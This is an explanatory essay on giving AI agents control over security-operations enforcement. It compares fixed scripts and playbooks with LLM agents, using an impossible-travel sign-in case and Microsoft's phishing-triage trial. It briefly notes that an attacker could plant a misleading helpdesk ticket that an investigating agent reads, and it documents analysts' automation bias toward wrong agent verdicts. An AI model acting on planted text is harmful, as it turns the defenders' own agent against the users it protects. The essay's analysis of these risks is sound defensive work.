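# Autonomous AI in Security Operations: Its Risks, Who Answers for It, and What It Adds to Fixed Automation

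## What does it mean to let AI control a security system?

Security operations is the continuous work of watching an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks, and responding when one succeeds. The team that does it is called the security operations centre, or SOC. Software has long collected the SOC's data and carried out its instructions, while people judged what the data meant. By mid-2026, vendors were selling AI systems that take over part of that judgement. Some of these systems also act on their conclusions, locking a user's account or cutting a computer off the network without a person approving it first.

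### The SOC and the path of an alert

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit research company, describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. In a small business, whoever runs the computers may also handle security. A university or mid-sized company usually has a single central team, and other organisations pay an outside firm. A SOC needs the organisation's permission to interfere with other people's work, for example by locking someone's account, and MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the SOC's scope and authority.

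Suppose an employee's account signs in successfully from Dublin at 09:00 and from Warsaw, about 1,800 km away, at 09:20. A person or a program must decide whether to lock the account.

The case begins with two log records, each containing a user name, a time, a network address and a location estimated from that address. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. The term "incident" is narrower and covers only events that actually or imminently endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that break the law or the organisation's security rules. Much of a SOC's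 work is deciding whether something suspicious is an incident.

Detection comes next. The software company Elastic publishes a rule for this situation, *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, which reads the logs of Microsoft's sign-in service. Every 30 minutes it searches the previous 90 minutes for a user whose successful sign-ins are at least 500 km apart and imply a speed of 800 km/h or more. Dublin to Warsaw in 20 minutes implies 5,400 km/h, so the rule produces an alert, which is a message that something may be an attack. The rule compares whole regions, not only the first and last sign-in, so it also catches an account that appears in Dublin, then Warsaw, then Dublin again. Elastic describes that pattern as typical of attackers who replay a stolen session. Because the rule runs only every 30 minutes, the alert may come well after the intruder signs in.

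An analyst now triages the alert, checking whether it looks real and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no team has enough staff to do so. Analysts have long complained about the number of alerts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which analysts spend so long dismissing false positives (harmless events that a tool has flagged as attacks) that they risk missing real attacks.

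If the alert isn't dismissed in triage, an analyst investigates it. Elastic's instructions have the analyst compare the two sign-ins by browser, operating system and internet provider. A connection from a rented server is suspicious because employees rarely connect that way. So is a new authentication method registered minutes after the second sign-in, since intruders add one to keep their access. But innocent explanations are common, so the instructions also include asking the employee. The employee may be using a VPN, which sends traffic through a server somewhere else, or a desktop computer hosted in the cloud. Some mobile carriers also route traffic through a hub abroad, so an employee using a phone in Dublin can set off the same alert as a thief in Warsaw.

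Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. In this case, the analyst would cancel the account's open sessions, force a new sign-in and reset the password. Eradication removes whatever the intruder left behind, including any permissions granted to outside applications, which can survive a password reset. In recovery, staff restore service and confirm that it is working normally, and the employee gets back to work.

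### Detecting, recommending and enforcing

A machine can take part in this sequence in three ways. It can detect suspicious activity and produce the alert, recommend a response by telling the analyst that the account looks stolen and should be locked, or enforce the response by locking the account itself. A mistaken alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, and a mistaken recommendation does little further harm unless somebody follows it. A mistaken lock prevents an employee who had no part in the decision from opening her email.

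Enforcement actions differ in what they interrupt and how easily someone can reverse them. The table combines Elastic's responses to a stolen account, the actions Microsoft lists for automatic containment in its Defender security products, and several cases from *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), security practitioner Lenny Zeltser's guide to deciding what AI agents may do.

| Action | What it interrupts | What undoing it takes |
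|---|---|---|
| Cancel sessions and force a new sign-in | Use of a stolen session | The user signs in again |
| Reset a password | Sign-ins with a stolen password | The user sets up a new one |
| Disable an account | Misuse of the mailbox and spread to other systems | An administrator re-enables the account |
| Contain a user | The account's access to protected computers; the account itself stays active | An administrator lifts the restriction |
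| Isolate a computer | Almost all its network traffic, including an attacker's remote control | An operator reconnects it |
| Block a network address | Traffic to and from a suspect machine | An operator removes the block |
| Quarantine a file | Use of a suspected malicious file | Someone restores the saved copy, while it exists |
| Kill a process | A running program | The program restarts, but the contents of its memory are gone |
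| Purge an email | A phishing message's access to more readers | Only a copy saved beforehand brings it back |

Microsoft tells customers that their security teams can undo all of its automatic actions. Zeltser applies a stricter test to actions in general, which is whether the AI can put everything back by itself, in the same system, with the authority it already has. Isolating a computer passes. Quarantining a file fails because restoring it depends on a stored copy that the product deletes after a set number of days. Killing a process also fails, and it erases the program's memory, which may have been the only evidence if the program belonged to an attacker. Even an action that passes can cause a loss that undoing it doesn't repair. The Dublin employee's account can be re-enabled in a moment, but she has still lost the morning.

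### Rules, learned models and agents

Fixed automation is software that acts by rules written in advance, so the same input in the same state gives the same action. In Elastic's travel rule, for example, a person chose the thresholds of 500 km and 800 km/h, and anyone can read them. An organisation can connect such a rule to a playbook, a written sequence of response steps, and have a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform run those steps without further human involvement.

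A probabilistic system makes decisions using statistical patterns learned from data. Microsoft offers such a detector for the same problem, called "atypical travel". It learns how a new user signs in over 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. It then compares the travel time between two sign-ins with the user's past behaviour, and discounts VPNs and places from which colleagues regularly connect. If half the Dublin office reaches the internet through Warsaw, the learned detector can avoid raising alerts, while the fixed rule keeps producing them until somebody writes an exception. The drawback is that no one can point to a specific rule that determines when Warsaw counts as normal.

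Thurner and colleagues note that SOCs already used AI systems to find and classify anomalies before large language models (LLMs) arrived. LLMs are AI models trained on text that produce text, including decisions and commands. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that it can investigate and act over several steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, external tools and data sources, a memory, and a planning process. The agencies contrast agents with generative AI, whose output is normally meant for a person to use. They also advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but few of the actions in the table fit that description.

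An agent given the Dublin–Warsaw alert might look up the internet provider behind the second sign-in, compare the browsers, search for newly registered authentication methods, conclude that the session is stolen, and call the function that disables the account. Nobody programmed that sequence in advance, and the agent might have taken different steps if the first result had been different.

Some security systems already use machine learning to act on attacks as well as detect them. Microsoft's automatic containment runs on decision trees, neural networks and small language models, and Microsoft has published the timeline of one case at QNET, a direct-selling company. At 09:23:20 two detection engines flagged malicious code on a workstation. At 09:25:02 the system, having found no sign of spread to other machines, selected isolation as the response most likely to stop the attack, and by 09:25:28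 the computer was off the network. The sequence took 128 seconds and involved no analyst. This is a vendor's account of a success, so we can't tell from it how often the system isolates the wrong computer. Microsoft's stated standard is 99% precision, which would still allow one wrongful isolation in every hundred.

So a learned system at QNET was already choosing and taking an action, though it chose from a short list and used models built only for that purpose. The LLM agent adds breadth because it can decide which evidence to gather, when it has enough, and which of its available tools to use, even for kinds of alert it wasn't designed for.

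Security products are giving AI this kind of control at different speeds. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that Google's agent for investigating alerts and giving verdicts is generally available. They say it has handled more than five million alerts and cut the time for a typical analysis from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. Google's containment feature, which combines agents with fixed playbooks, was still in preview in June 2026. A month later, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced an agent that contains hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself, in under two minutes on average, which is very close to the two-cities case. These are the companies' own figures.

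### Authority, autonomy and the five levels

Zeltser distinguishes an AI agent's authority, which is what it may do, from its autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. The phrase "autonomous AI" blurs the two, but judging an agent's risk requires knowing both. An agent that may disable every account in the company, but only after a person approves each case, has great authority and little autonomy. An agent that may only cancel sessions, but does so on its own, has little authority and great autonomy.

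For autonomy he adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The right-hand column here applies his levels to the Dublin–Warsaw alert.

| Level | Division of work | The sign-in alert |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Manual | A person does everything | An analyst investigates and locks the account |
| L1 Advisory | AI recommends and drafts; a person performs every action | The agent proposes a lock; the analyst carries it out |
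| L2 Supervised | AI performs the action once a person has approved it | The analyst approves and the agent locks |
| L3 Conditional | AI acts alone within set limits; a person handles exceptions | The agent locks ordinary accounts and refers an administrator's account to a person |
| L4 Independent | AI acts alone; a person audits afterwards | The agent locks the account and someone reviews the log later |

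In a shorter version for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser places the biggest jump in authority between L2 and L3, because from L3 upwards the AI no longer waits for someone to approve every step. He also sets the level separately for each kind of action, so the same agent could read logs at L4 and lock accounts at L2. He records each level in a table, along with who answers for it.

Most organisations seem to stop just short of letting AI act without human approval. In *Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security tools, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions independently, 70% required human approval, and 13% allowed only recommendations. These arrangements may be loosely defined. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

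Practitioners' views are more cautious than the product announcements. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all with experience of LLMs. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these judgements concern models that are no longer the most capable. This limitation matters less because the interviewees blamed the models less than the state of their own SOCs and people's tendency to over-rely on AI.

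Zeltser's scale measures how far removed a person is from a decision, and software without AI would score much the same. A ten-line script that disables every account flagged by the travel rule also acts without approval, and organisations could run such scripts long before AI agents were available. A sceptic can fairly ask why organisations should replace a readable rule with an opaque model. What can go wrong when an AI system decides to lock the Dublin employee's account, and who answers for it? And what does the AI add that the script could not already do?

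## How much do scripts and control loops already do?

Sceptics point out that companies were selling software that cut off suspected attackers long before anyone connected a language model to a security operations centre (SOC). NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) covers products that end a user's session, block an account or reconfigure a firewall without waiting for a person. Network-based IDPS products had by then been on sale for more than ten years.

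### How a control loop works

Much of this software runs as a control loop, a process that repeatedly measures a system, compares it with a desired state and acts on the difference. A thermostat does this for a room. If it is set to 20 °C and measures 18 °C, it switches on the heating, then measures again. Because it keeps measuring, it can correct for heat lost through an open window without predicting how much will escape.

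Computer scientists gave the idea a standard form in the early 2000s. IBM had warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run. To address this, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, proposed systems that would run themselves according to goals that administrators set. In this design, software called an autonomic manager looks after a resource such as a server or database. It monitors the resource and its surroundings, analyses the measurements for signs of trouble, plans a change, executes it, and then repeats the cycle. The four stages share a store of knowledge, which might hold thresholds, the layout of the network and a record of earlier problems.

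The plan included defence against attackers from the start. Kephart and Chess expected administrators to hand over control gradually, with the software first collecting information, then advising, and finally making and acting on lower-level decisions. Zeltser's levels of autonomy are much the same. Kephart and Chess also thought that engineers could get there "without magic and without fully solving the AI problem", which is close to what the sceptic says today.

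The model doesn't settle the dispute, though, because it doesn't specify how the analysis is done. A fixed threshold can do it, and so can a learned model. Kephart and Chess themselves suggested diagnosing faults with a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities. So the existence of control loops isn't an argument against AI, and the sceptic has to defend loops whose analysis and planning follow rules that people wrote.

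### Loops that security teams already run

Fail2ban, a small program for Linux servers, runs a complete control loop with a few settings. Any server on the internet receives a stream of password guesses from strangers. Fail2ban reads the log of failed logins and blocks any network address with too many failures. *How Fail2ban Works to Protect Services on a Linux Server*, a guide from the hosting company DigitalOcean, explains that an administrator chooses how many failures to tolerate, how far back to count them (ten minutes by default) and how long a ban lasts (also ten minutes). Another setting lists exempt addresses, so that the server doesn't lock itself out. According to HPC Wiki's *Fail2ban (Admin Guide)*, the ban can grow longer each time the program blocks the same address, and an administrator can lift it by hand.

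An intrusion prevention system watches network traffic, or the activity on one computer, for signs of attack. According to NIST, it differs from an intrusion detection system only in that it also tries to stop the attack. Some of its responses are milder than a block, such as removing an infected attachment from an email and letting the rest through. Administrators set the response for each type of alert and can usually turn prevention off so that the system only reports.

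SOAR platforms reach further, because they connect the many separate products in a SOC and run playbooks across them. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2017, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (2021). *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks* (2023) notes that playbooks can be fully automated, partly automated or manual. *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example playbook for phishing, in which emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. The table sets it beside the other two tools.

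| Step | Fail2ban | Intrusion prevention system | Phishing playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Reads the login records | Inspects traffic | Opens a ticket; examines the email's header, content and attachments |
| Compare | Counts recent failures from each address against a limit | Matches traffic with patterns of known attacks | Checks addresses and files against information about known threats |
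| Decide | Bans the address if the count is too high | Selects the response set for that type of alert | Follows the branch written for that result |
| Act | Adds a firewall rule | Ends the connection or blocks its source | Removes unread copies, updates protection, notifies users |
| Measure again | Keeps reading, and bans again if the guessing resumes | Keeps inspecting | Closes the case; only a new alert restarts it |

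Fail2ban and the playbook are both called automation, but the last row shows that Fail2ban keeps monitoring what it acted on, while the playbook stops after its last step. If the attacker has already used a stolen password by the time the playbook finishes, another tool has to detect that.

Published playbooks also contain few enforcement steps. Schlette and colleagues examined 1,221 playbooks from 14 sources, mostly SOAR vendors. The median playbook had 10 steps, and on average about 97% of the steps ran without a person. But only 5.5% of the 16,821 steps were countermeasures, such as blocking an address or quarantining a computer. The others gathered evidence, reformatted data, updated tickets or determined which step came next, so the software in these playbooks mostly did the clerical work around the decision. The playbooks, collected in 2022 and 2023, are generic templates that organisations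 must adapt, so a company's private playbooks may enforce more.

### The two-cities rule as a script

An organisation can automate the enforcement too. The following script uses the thresholds from Elastic's travel rule and adds a response. It is written in pseudocode, which has the structure of a program but uses ordinary words.

```
when a user signs in successfully:
    previous = the user's last successful sign-in
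    distance = km between the two locations
    hours    = time between the two sign-ins, at least 1 minute
    speed    = distance / hours

    if distance >= 500 and speed >= 800:
        revoke the user's open sessions
        lock the account for 60 minutes
        open a ticket with both sign-ins, the speed
            and the version of this rule

every minute:
    unlock each account whose 60 minutes have passed
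```

In the Dublin–Warsaw case, the script locks the account at 09:20 and unlocks it at 10:20. It requires a minimum distance between sign-ins because location estimates are rough. Without that minimum, two sign-ins a minute apart that appear to be 20 km apart would imply travel at 1,200 km/h. Because the lock expires, a mistake locks the employee out for only an hour, and an analyst can use the ticket to review the case during that time.

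Anyone in the organisation can read these lines and dispute them. Before using them, an engineer can run them on three months of old sign-ins and count the accounts they would have locked. Fail2ban includes a utility for this kind of test, which runs a filter against an existing log file, according to the technical reference site Datacadamia. The engineer can then run the script on live sign-ins with the lock disabled, much as administrators do with an intrusion prevention system they don't yet trust.

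The script is a text file, so the organisation can keep it under version control. If someone raises the limit from 800 to 1,000 km/h, the change appears as one altered line with a name and a date, and the organisation can require a second person to approve it. When the employee complains, an investigator can run the same version of the script on the same two log records and get the same result. The organisation must also have kept the version of the database used at the time to convert network addresses into places, since an updated copy might put the second sign-in somewhere else. With those records, her manager can tell her which condition locked her out.

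### The sceptic's argument in premises

The argument now has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Software can already trigger the enforcement actions that an AI system would take.
2. People can write the conditions for those actions as rules.
3. So AI adds only uncertainty.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An AI agent disables an account by calling the same function that a script would call, and being an AI gives it no new power over the account. The open question is when to call the function, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise.

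It can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that someone who already knows about a case can write a rule for it, as in the script above for Dublin and Warsaw. The conclusion depends on the stronger reading, that an organisation can use the data it has to write and maintain rules for most of the cases that matter before the attacks arrive. This is realistic for some incidents. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article on AI investigators in the SOC, argues that SOAR platforms handle repetitive incidents perfectly well without language models.

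Elsewhere, the conditions are often not written down. In *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues describe most playbooks as unstructured or only partly structured, which limits how far software can run them. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) cites several empirical studies in which playbooks prescribe actions too vague to execute directly, though it is not a neutral source because it proposes an AI alternative. An experienced analyst can follow the instruction "Contain the affected account", but a program needs a rule for which accounts count as affected. The gap could reflect a lack of effort in writing rules more than a limit on what rules can express, but the sceptic still can't cite these playbooks as proof that the rules exist.

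The word "uncertainty" in the conclusion could refer to whether the account is stolen or to how the software will behave. Scripts and learned models both face the first kind, and a learned model adds the second. A script's action is predictable but can still be wrong. NIST says that no detection product can eliminate false positives and false negatives, and that reducing one usually increases the other. A rule that locks an innocent employee's account will lock it again under the same conditions.

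Predictable automation can still cause a lot of damage. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying the goals. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed Windows computers around the world without needing a decision by an AI agent.

### Where fixed rules fail

Somebody has to think of a case before writing a rule for it. NIST gives the example of a signature (a pattern that matches a known threat) that looks for an email attachment named "freepics.exe". If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Our script is just as easy to evade. A thief in Warsaw who waits a little over two and a quarter hours after the employee's last sign-in appears to travel at less than 800 km/h, and a thief who rents a server in Dublin doesn't appear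 to travel at all. The rules' readability helps thieves as well as defenders, because Elastic publishes its thresholds.

SOAR platforms have more rules but can still be unprepared for new threats. According to *IC-SECURE* (2023), which presents a system for helping analysts write playbooks, most platforms use rules to match alerts with playbooks, and the existing playbooks may be useless against a new kind of alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of SOCs respond to alerts from software on individual computers, while 63% respond to evidence from analysts who go looking for intruders. Crowley argues that a SOC that relies only on automatic triggers is defending against threats it has already anticipated.

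Other failures happen because the log lacks facts the script needs. The script has no access to the employee's travel plans, and it can't tell a thief in Warsaw from an employee using a VPN server there. The usual remedy is a whitelist, a list of addresses that the rule ignores. This reduces false alarms for employees, but it also makes the rule easier to evade, because exempting a popular VPN service exempts every thief who uses it.

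Antipov lists more mundane gaps: servers with wrong clocks, logs that record local time without a time zone, missing equipment inventories, and software that administrators installed without recording the change. He is writing about AI investigators, but the same gaps affect scripts. Suppose an employee signs in at Warsaw airport at 09:00 local time and in Dublin at 11:10 local time. Warsaw is an hour ahead, so the sign-ins are 3 hours 10 minutes apart. If the log omits the time zones, the script calculates 2 hours 10 minutes and a speed of about 830 km/h, and locks her out even though she took a normal flight. Antipov also warns that automatic protection without an inventory could interrupt sales or cut a company off from its backups, because the software has no record of what each machine is for.

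A loop can also keep reacting to the results of its own actions. Suppose the Warsaw thief has the employee's password, and nobody has dealt with the ticket when the lock expires at 10:20. The thief signs in again at 10:21. The script sees that the previous sign-in also came from Warsaw, finds no travel, and allows it. At 10:25 the employee signs in from Dublin, and her sign-in triggers another lock. The same cycle can happen without a thief if an employee's laptop connects through Dublin and her phone through a carrier's hub in Warsaw. Her account locks, unlocks, and locks again the next time she signs in on both devices.

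Engineers call this oscillation, because the system swings between two states and never settles. Kephart and Chess warned of a larger version, in which several self-managing components keep adapting to one another's changes. A simple fix for the script is to let it lock an account automatically at most once a day and refer any repetition to an analyst. But the programmer has to notice the cycle first, and probably won't until an angry employee complains.

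Finally, a rule that bans addresses for certain behaviour can block the wrong person, sometimes because an attacker deliberately triggered it. In Coopdevs' *How To Manage Fail2ban*, an administrator describes learning about the tool's ban settings after being accidentally banned from their own server. Addresses also don't reliably identify people. Network Computing, a trade publication, advised administrators against long bans because internet providers assign many addresses at random, so an innocent customer may later inherit a blocked one. It also advised against banning an address based on traffic that involves no established connection, because an attacker can forge the sender's address and trick the system into blocking a customer or supplier.

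Rules that lock accounts after failed logins are open to a simpler attack, since anyone who knows a user name can type wrong passwords until the account locks. The travel script avoids this because it counts only successful sign-ins. An attacker who can edit the rule, for example by adding an address to the whitelist, gains far more than one who can only trigger it. Kephart and Chess also foresaw that altering a system's high-level policies would give an attacker more leverage than anything possible in a system that people run by hand.

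### Why satisfied SOCs run few playbooks

A SOC could address most of these failures by writing more rules, but every rule has to be maintained. Gunter Ollmann reports in IOActive's *Getting Your SOC SOARing Despite AI* (2024) that the SOCs most satisfied with their SOAR platforms keep fewer than a dozen playbooks. He bases this on his own experience of building such systems and gives no figures. The 147 respondents to Schlette and colleagues' questionnaire worked for organisations with an average of 24.5 playbooks, but the numbers varied so widely that a dozen would not be unusual.

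Ollmann's explanation is that playbooks need constant upkeep. New systems, policies and owners keep arriving, and vendors keep changing the connectors that playbooks use to send commands, so an unmaintained playbook goes stale or breaks. His main example is phishing. Every SOC has a playbook for it, but the term covers so many threats and responses that the playbook becomes complex and brittle. A team can write one long playbook with many branches or a separate one for each variant. Experienced teams choose the long one, which is easier to maintain but needs analysts who know the business well. *IC-SECURE* likewise reports that analysts must write new playbooks or revise old ones each time the SOC adds a security tool.

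A broken playbook may also go unnoticed. If the sign-in service renames the field that holds the location, a badly written travel script might have no distance to calculate and stop locking accounts without sending anyone an error message. The security team could then mistake the lack of lockouts for a lack of attacks.

Survey figures support Ollmann on the effort automation takes. In SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), about 68% of respondents named the engineering effort to deploy and maintain automation as the hardest part of SOAR, ahead of software costs at 48%. About 59% of organizations used more than ten security tools, each of which a playbook may have to work with. Phishing response was the most commonly automated process, but only 52% of organizations had automated it, even though every SOC is familiar with phishing.

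The shortage was still there two years later. When Crowley asked 69 security leaders in 2026 for the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, lack of automation and orchestration ranked near the top, behind poor visibility of the organisation's systems. These leaders evidently wanted more automation than they had, which counts against the idea that existing scripts are enough.

Ollmann doubted that AI was the remedy. He advised SOCs to be wary of products that make playbooks easier to create, because teams already tend to write a new playbook when they can't find or repair the old one. Vendors also made broader promises, including AI that would create and maintain playbooks by itself, and he hoped that a tenth of these might eventually come true. He wrote that in October 2024, nearly two years before Blackpoint announced an agent that contains hijacked accounts on its own. His objection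 to accumulating playbooks also applies less to a system that can investigate an alert without one.

Cost may not be the only thing holding automation back. OPSWAT, a security company, summarises a SANS survey in which 90% of organisations used automated detection tools but only 13% had fully automated their response. *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, from Swimlane, which sells automation software, puts the adoption of automated incident response at 39%, which may include partial automation. The 13% is close to the 14% in Darktrace's survey who let AI act without approval. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the match may be a coincidence. But it would make sense if much of the reluctance were about letting any software lock people out unsupervised, whether an AI model or a short, readable script made the decision.

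## What can AI do that a script cannot?

The sceptic's argument depends on people being able to write the conditions for an enforcement action before the attack. AI weakens that argument if it correctly decides cases for which nobody wrote a rule, or for which writing one would take too much work. It might do this by reading ordinary prose, choosing each step of an investigation based on what the last one found, using tools that nobody connected in advance, or responding to an attack that nobody foresaw. It might also help earlier, by writing rules that a script then runs.

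*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an AI agent as working in a loop. The agent takes in the current state, such as an alert, chooses an action, such as a database query, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next action. It may repeat this many times before it reaches a verdict. Fail2ban also runs in a loop, but a person decided in advance what it measures and how it responds to each result.

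### An agent investigates the two cities

Suppose the travel rule raises its usual alert after a sign-in from Dublin at 09:00 and another from Warsaw at 09:20. This time the organisation has given an agent permission to read the sign-in logs, helpdesk tickets and shared documents. The table lists the steps of one invented investigation and what a script would need for each.

| The agent's step | What it finds | What a script would need |
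|---|---|---|
| Looks up the Warsaw address | It belongs to a firm that rents out servers, which fits both a thief and a VPN | The same lookup |
| Compares the two sign-ins | The browser is identical, which fits a VPN but also a stolen session | A comparison of two fields |
| Searches recent helpdesk tickets from the employee's team | On Monday a colleague wrote that a new client's software sends their traffic "through some Polish gateway" | A database field for such changes, and someone who fills it in |
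| Opens the client's setup guide | A paragraph gives the gateway's address, and it matches | Advance knowledge of the guide and of where the address appears in it |
| Checks what the account did after 09:20 | No new authentication method and no rule forwarding mail elsewhere | Two more lookups |

The agent closes the alert and suggests an exception for the gateway. If the addresses had not matched, it might have cancelled the employee's sessions.

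A script could do most of this. It could run every lookup on every alert, because the lookups take few resources. An engineer could give each result a score, such as two points for a rented server and three for a new authentication method, and have the script lock the account at four points. So an agent's ability to choose its next step adds little when the possible steps are few and known.

The choice matters more when one finding reveals where to look next. The agent had no reason to open the client's guide until the ticket mentioned the client. A programmer who had seen this case could write a rule for it, but in the next one the explanation may be in a travel booking or a chat message. The sceptic's premise is weakest when the deciding evidence is in prose that nobody wrote for a machine to read. Relying on such prose also has a drawback, because a thief who controlled a colleague's account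 could have filed that ticket. A rule that reads only sign-in records would have ignored the ticket.

The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company already uses an LLM-based application to triage "impossible traveler" alerts. The interview includes no error rate, so we can't tell whether the application does better than a scoring script would.

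### Text, unfamiliar tools and unforeseen attacks

Scripts can process text when its form is predictable, such as a web address in an email or a known phrase in a log, but they can't reliably tell whether a message from "the finance director" makes sense given what the company is doing that week. Older machine-learning filters fall somewhere between fixed patterns and LLMs in what they can handle. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that his SOC had built an LLM application to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and that the results had pleasantly surprised him so far.

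Writing about an incident is harder to hand over completely to AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that an LLM wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the LLM, the summaries could take less effort to write and read better.

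AI can also save time when analysts need to read logs from unfamiliar equipment. A member of a red team, which attacks its own organisation to test the defences, described receiving a log from a Cisco wireless controller in a format he didn't know. He gave an LLM the device's documentation and then the log, and the LLM helped him understand it. A script could do the same work, but someone would first have to write a parser, a program that splits each line of the log into fields. An engineer would write one if the SOC monitored that device every day, but this takes too long to be useful for a device that turns up once, in the middle of an investigation.

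An LLM's general knowledge doesn't include the details of a particular company's operations, though. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. One line in a script or in the model's instructions would have prevented the mistake, but either way a person has to supply that information.

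Several of the practitioners doubted that LLMs could handle truly new attacks. One engineer argued that a model would have had no data from which to learn to recognise a skilled group that uses its own tools. This may be too pessimistic. An intruder with a new tool still has to do familiar things, such as stealing passwords or forwarding mail, and a model may recognise that behaviour without knowing the tool. But a rule can look for the same behaviour. A script can also refer anything it doesn't recognise to an analyst, so an AI system that acts on an unforeseen case has to do better than referring it would.

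### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most careful measurement of what AI adds to triage comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. These emails are a good test of the sceptic's argument because they are mostly free text and had already reached someone's inbox, presumably after passing automatic filters. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

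Experts examined 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported and judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and randomly divided them into three groups:

- The control group, with 52 analysts, worked through the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "Aware" group, with 56, received the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, and could read its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
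- The "Blind" group, with 59, received the emails in the same order as the Aware group but didn't know that an AI system had arranged them.

Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four points for identifying an attack and one for clearing a harmless email.

The agent made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some to see how analysts would respond to a wrong verdict. He reversed the agent's verdict on certain emails and replaced its explanation with one that supported the false verdict. Each queue contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one attack labelled harmless, and one harmless email labelled malicious. Each queue therefore imitated an agent that catches 80% of attacks and whose malicious verdicts are right 80% of the time. Bono says these rates are close to what Microsoft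 measures internally on large samples. He told the Aware group how accurate each kind of verdict was.

Bono calculated that analysts in the Aware group would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group if the agent had closed every email not labelled malicious, as the product does, leaving them to review only the rest. The analysts actually reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono based the calculation on their speed and accuracy on those labelled malicious.

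The gain is large mainly because attacks are rare. Only about 12% of the original emails were malicious. An analyst working by hand must open every email, while a perfect filter would leave only the attacks to open. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping mail the agent judged harmless, and the other 17% to the analysts' use of its verdicts and explanations. He repeated the calculation with a less accurate agent and with a larger share of malicious mail.

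| Agent's accuracy | Malicious share of mail | Attacks found per analyst minute, relative to manual work | Share of the gain from skipping mail judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| Perfect | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The top row probably overstates the gain. An agent that misses a fifth of all attacks would still catch 11 in a row about 9% of the time, so the perfect result on the original emails is weak evidence of perfect accuracy. Given Microsoft's internal figure, the fivefold gain looks more realistic for mail like Microsoft's. Even the 3.1-fold gain, Bono's pessimistic case, would matter to a busy SOC.

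The added speed would not be worth it if more attacks got through. The control group caught 79% of attacks by hand. With an 80% accurate agent, the figure is 70%, because the agent closes a fifth of the attacks before analysts see them and the analysts confirm 88% of the rest. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated a statistically insignificant loss of four percentage points and concluded that the productivity gains came without a loss of protection. I read this result more cautiously because a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

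The agent did reduce false alarms. Fewer than half of the emails that the control group called malicious were malicious, compared with a calculated 88% for the 80% accurate agent.

More worryingly, when the agent made a planted error and labelled an attack harmless, analysts in the Aware group missed the attack 46% of the time, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. 54% of the Aware group accepted it, and 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email, so they weren't simply approving whatever the agent flagged.

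Bono treats the missed attacks as a reason to let the agent close harmless-looking emails without review, because reviewers who can see its verdict mostly agree with it. But the control group caught 83% of those attacks, so an organisation could just as reasonably have analysts check a sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

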